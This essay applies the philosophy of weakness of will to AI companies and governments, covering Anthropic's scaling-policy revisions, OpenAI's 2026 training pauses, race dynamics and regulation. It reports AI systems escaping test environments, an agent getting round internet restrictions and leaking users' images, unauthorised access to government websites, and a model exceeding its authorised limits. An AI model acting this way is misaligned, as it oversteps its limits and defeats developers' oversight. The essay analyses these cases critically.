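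*Group Agency* also has critics. After an empirical test, *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* concludes that the dilemma is about the design of institutions and doesn't reveal group minds. We expect a single person to be consistent, but majority voting can't guarantee consistency. This conclusion seems right for a board that only holds three votes. It is less convincing for a company that has announced the first two results as its official position and planned around them, because its conduct can then conflict with that position and those plans.

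The same votes can also produce epistemic akrasia. Suppose the directors vote on whether the safety tests were sound, whether sound tests with these results are enough to show that the model is dangerous, and whether it is dangerous. Omar thinks the tests were sound but not enough, and Lena thinks they would have been enough if they had been sound, so neither concludes that the model is dangerous. The board therefore accepts that its evidence is good and sufficient, but not that the model is dangerous. It is omissively akratic, although each director believes exactly what they think the evidence supports.

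Directors can also vote tactically. If Omar knows that the premises will decide the matter, he can prevent a pause by voting that the model is safe. The minutes will then show that the board found the model safe by two votes to one. Anyone who read them would conclude that the company disagreed with the warning, when two of its three directors accepted it and disagreed about what to do.

### Safety frameworks as precommitments

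A *precommitment* is a rule or arrangement that someone adopts in advance to bind their later conduct. In the *Odyssey*, for example, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Organisations seem well placed to make precommitments because they can write them into their procedures. The philosopher Peter French argued for this reason that companies should be less prone to weakness than people. Silver replies with a simplified version of the Volkswagen scandal, in which a carmaker has plenty of rules but they don't guide what it does. The company adopts a policy of meeting the legal standards for its cars, but cheats on the tests when it finds that easier.

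Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this policy was the first framework of its kind and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic defined levels of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, the company would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

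Anthropic's policy was less binding than it looked. The first version let the company relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also rewrite the whole policy, as Holden Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky, who led the most recent rewrite, accepts that people thought the company had made commitments it couldn't back out of, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

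Karnofsky says he expected companies to keep such policies because breaking them would be embarrassing, not because the policies would work like ropes. He describes one case where a policy seems to have worked this way. Anthropic wanted to make its models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving help that their developers have tried to block. This took work from people across the company, many of whom had other priorities and different ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks they would not have managed it without the policy, because some would have made it a priority and others wouldn't. If he is right, the policy gave the company some of the unity that an akratic group lacks in Pettit's account.

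The pledge to pause also harmed the company's judgement. A company that promises to pause when it judges a model dangerous can keep that promise without pausing if it never judges a model dangerous. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The engineer who was fond of her bridge similarly avoided an unwelcome conclusion by deciding not to trust strain gauges. A rule against practical weakness can therefore encourage an organisation to misread its evidence.

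### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge?

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had been much less conclusive than it had hoped. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Future models would also need some safeguards that no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND, for example, says that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

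The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its closest competitors can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no general promise to delay if a rival is close behind and has weaker safeguards, which is the situation the change was meant to prepare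 for.

On Davidson's definition, Anthropic wasn't akratic when it dropped its pledge to pause. It said that pausing alone could make the world less safe, so it was acting on its stated judgement. Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution under the pressure it was meant to resist. A pledge to pause is meant to hold a company back when it wants to keep up with its rivals, and Anthropic dropped its pledge largely because it might have to keep up with them. On Holton's account, it was therefore weak-willed unless dropping the pledge was reasonable.

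There is a good case that it was. Anthropic had learned from two and a half years of experience, and it announced the change before it had to stop under the pledge. Karnofsky had been arguing for a new policy for about a year. He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next important capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to keeping the pledge and falling behind, or keeping it and then using the exception for competitors, because they preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

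But Anthropic had foreseen competition and made an exception for it, and could have waited to see whether it needed to use that exception. Williams and Freund also point out that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. Many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

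Karnofsky replies that a rigid rule makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it predicted the future correctly, and that otherwise it can make it harder to do the right thing. He would like critics to judge each change on its merits. This is reasonable advice for an impartial judge, but the people who decide whether Anthropic's reasons are good enough work for a company with a financial interest in the answer. People adopt precommitments because they don't expect to judge such reasons well later. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and 8 July. A rule that the company can change this easily gives it little protection against its own weakness, even if every change is an improvement.

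The replacement policy has one clear advantage, in that it gives Anthropic less reason to deny a danger and puts the company's judgement on record in case it later acts against it. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and promises to say so when a model poses a serious risk, even if it intends to go ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight body must approve the report.

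Anthropic has also published safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. This shows that the company can meet a goal without a binding promise. But the goal didn't require it to hold back a product, so meeting it is little evidence of what the company would do if safety and sales conflicted.

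### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following months. In August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company also said it was slowing the release of new models.

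In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway. It had announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and it restricted access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities. Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. At the end of September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

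None of this is clearly akratic. A company can slow its releases without stopping them, and releasing Astra would have been akratic only if OpenAI had judged the restrictions inadequate. When OpenAI judged that it couldn't safely continue training, it stopped, as an enkratic company would.

A better criticism is that OpenAI acted so late. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes the incidents before the September pause. An AI agent got round its internet restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. There was also unauthorised access to government websites. People had warned for years that AI systems might escape their developers' control. If OpenAI thought its precautions were good enough, it misjudged the evidence. If staff judged them inadequate and managers carried on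 to meet a deadline, the company may have been akratic, depending on whose judgement counts as the company's. The pauses don't show which happened. By 1 December it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended.

### Does stopping alone only help competitors?

A company that carries on because it believes that stopping would increase the danger isn't akratic. Whether the belief is true depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose that a careful company is sure to build a very powerful system first unless it pauses, and that there is then a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A pause would let it cut this to 6 per cent, but a careless rival might overtake it, and if the rival gets there first, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If *q* is the chance that the rival overtakes, the risk after a pause is:

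(1 − *q*) × 6 + *q* × 20 = 6 + 14*q* per cent.

This is less than 10 per cent if *q* is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent. On these invented figures, a company should pause if it has a comfortable lead but not if it is level with its rival. Anthropic drew roughly this distinction in February, when it promised to delay only if it was ahead or its competitors were careful.

The argument also depends on the length of the pause, since Karnofsky was objecting to one that might last for years. In November, Anthropic took smaller steps without waiting for its competitors. It paused the general release of new advanced models, postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company said the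 six-week delay to training wasn't a response to a safety incident.

Anthropic announced these steps eleven days after its shares began trading, and Amodei called the delays costly. Accepting a costly delay is better evidence of what a company judges best than publishing an essay. Anthropic's decision also shows that competition doesn't excuse every refusal to slow down. If Anthropic could delay by six weeks, a rival that says it can't delay at all needs to explain why its position is different.

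Amodei had called for a slowdown in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats these proposals and rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe otherwise.

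Critics can use that sentence as a test. If Anthropic decided that it couldn't build AI safely and carried on, it would be acting against a judgement its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described in advance. But Amodei doesn't say how the company would decide, and its current policy requires delay only in the two situations the policy describes.

Amodei also defends Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". New recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

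Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* centers its objection on this admission. By competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages others to improve their safety practices, but it also encourages them to build superintelligence faster. If its idea of good practice is still badly inadequate, as Zvi thinks, the improvement isn't worth the added speed. His point also affects the calculation above, which treats the rival's speed as fixed. If the rival is hurrying partly because the careful company is, a pause might slow the rival too, and the chance of being overtaken would be smaller than the company feared.

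Zvi also says that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. Zvi and Amodei disagree about the evidence, so if Zvi is right, Anthropic is making a terrible mistake, but it isn't acting against its own judgement.

OpenAI's leaders say they face a similar problem. Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI systems should surpass people. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they said the September pause was a real competitive setback and showed how hard it is to take precautions without knowing whether other laboratories apply similar standards. In September, Altman had already discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie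 promises it's being responsible*.

If both companies mean this, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on regardless of what the other does. In an assurance game, each would rather slow down if the others did, and lacks only the assurance that they would. The players can solve it by finding a reliable way to check on each other. Karnofsky, however, doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he doubts that other developers would hold back if Anthropic did.

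A company that believes only collective action will work has a reason to try to bring it about. Williams and Freund complained in March that Anthropic was campaigning for stronger regulation less than its own argument required. Anthropic has since done more. Amodei's second essay outlines legislation that would require testing and limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes plans for a policy framework on the pace of development. Altman and Brockman ask for common standards but propose no way to enforce them, as Webtekno points out. They may think voluntary standards would be enough. But if they privately think only enforcement would work and are avoiding a political fight, OpenAI is a better candidate for akrasia than its pauses suggest.

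### Governments and the evidence dilemma

Governments have the authority to restrain every company in their territory, but they can say that they don't yet know enough to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, calls their problem an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on early and limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but the harm may come while governments wait for stronger evidence.

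Anthropic's efforts to assess whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon show how long uncertainty about a risk can last. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that they are safe. But passing these tests doesn't show that the models would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. A government that waits for conclusive evidence about the latest model may therefore never have it.

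A government is practically akratic only if it has judged that it should act, is able to, and doesn't. Waiting isn't akratic if the government judges that the evidence is too weak to justify acting. Waiting may still be a mistake, because a cheap precaution can be worth paying for even when the danger is unlikely, as Marian's £20 barrier was. In that case, critics should argue about the standard of evidence, because more warnings of the same kind won't help.

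It is often hard to say what a government has judged. A safety institute might conclude that new rules are necessary while the legislature never votes on them, and an expert report isn't a government's judgement even if ministers commissioned it. The three directors raise the same problem, except that here the people who accept the warning and the people who decide what to do may belong to different bodies. If no procedure makes the institute's conclusion the government's own, inaction is a sign of poor organisation or of disagreement between parts of the government rather than of akrasia.

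The United States government may also accept some risk in return for other things it wants. Anthropic said in February that federal policy had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth. In September, President Trump and several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to police themselves. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. But it is voluntary, so it has the same weakness as a precommitment that a company can rewrite. The administration's decision to sign would be akratic only if it had concluded that voluntary promises weren't enough. Amodei has publicly argued for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations.

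California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and Williams and Freund say it also requires quarterly reports on those risks. The state based these requirements partly on frameworks that companies had already adopted voluntarily. Anthropic meets the requirements through a separate compliance document and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

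SB 53 doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer has to stop, so it can't replace the pledge that Anthropic dropped. It does make companies put their assessments in writing. If a company reported that a model posed an unacceptable risk and released it anyway without giving a reason, outsiders would have much better evidence of akrasia than they have now. The company could avoid giving them that evidence by writing a more reassuring report, which is why Amodei's proposal for independent testing matters.
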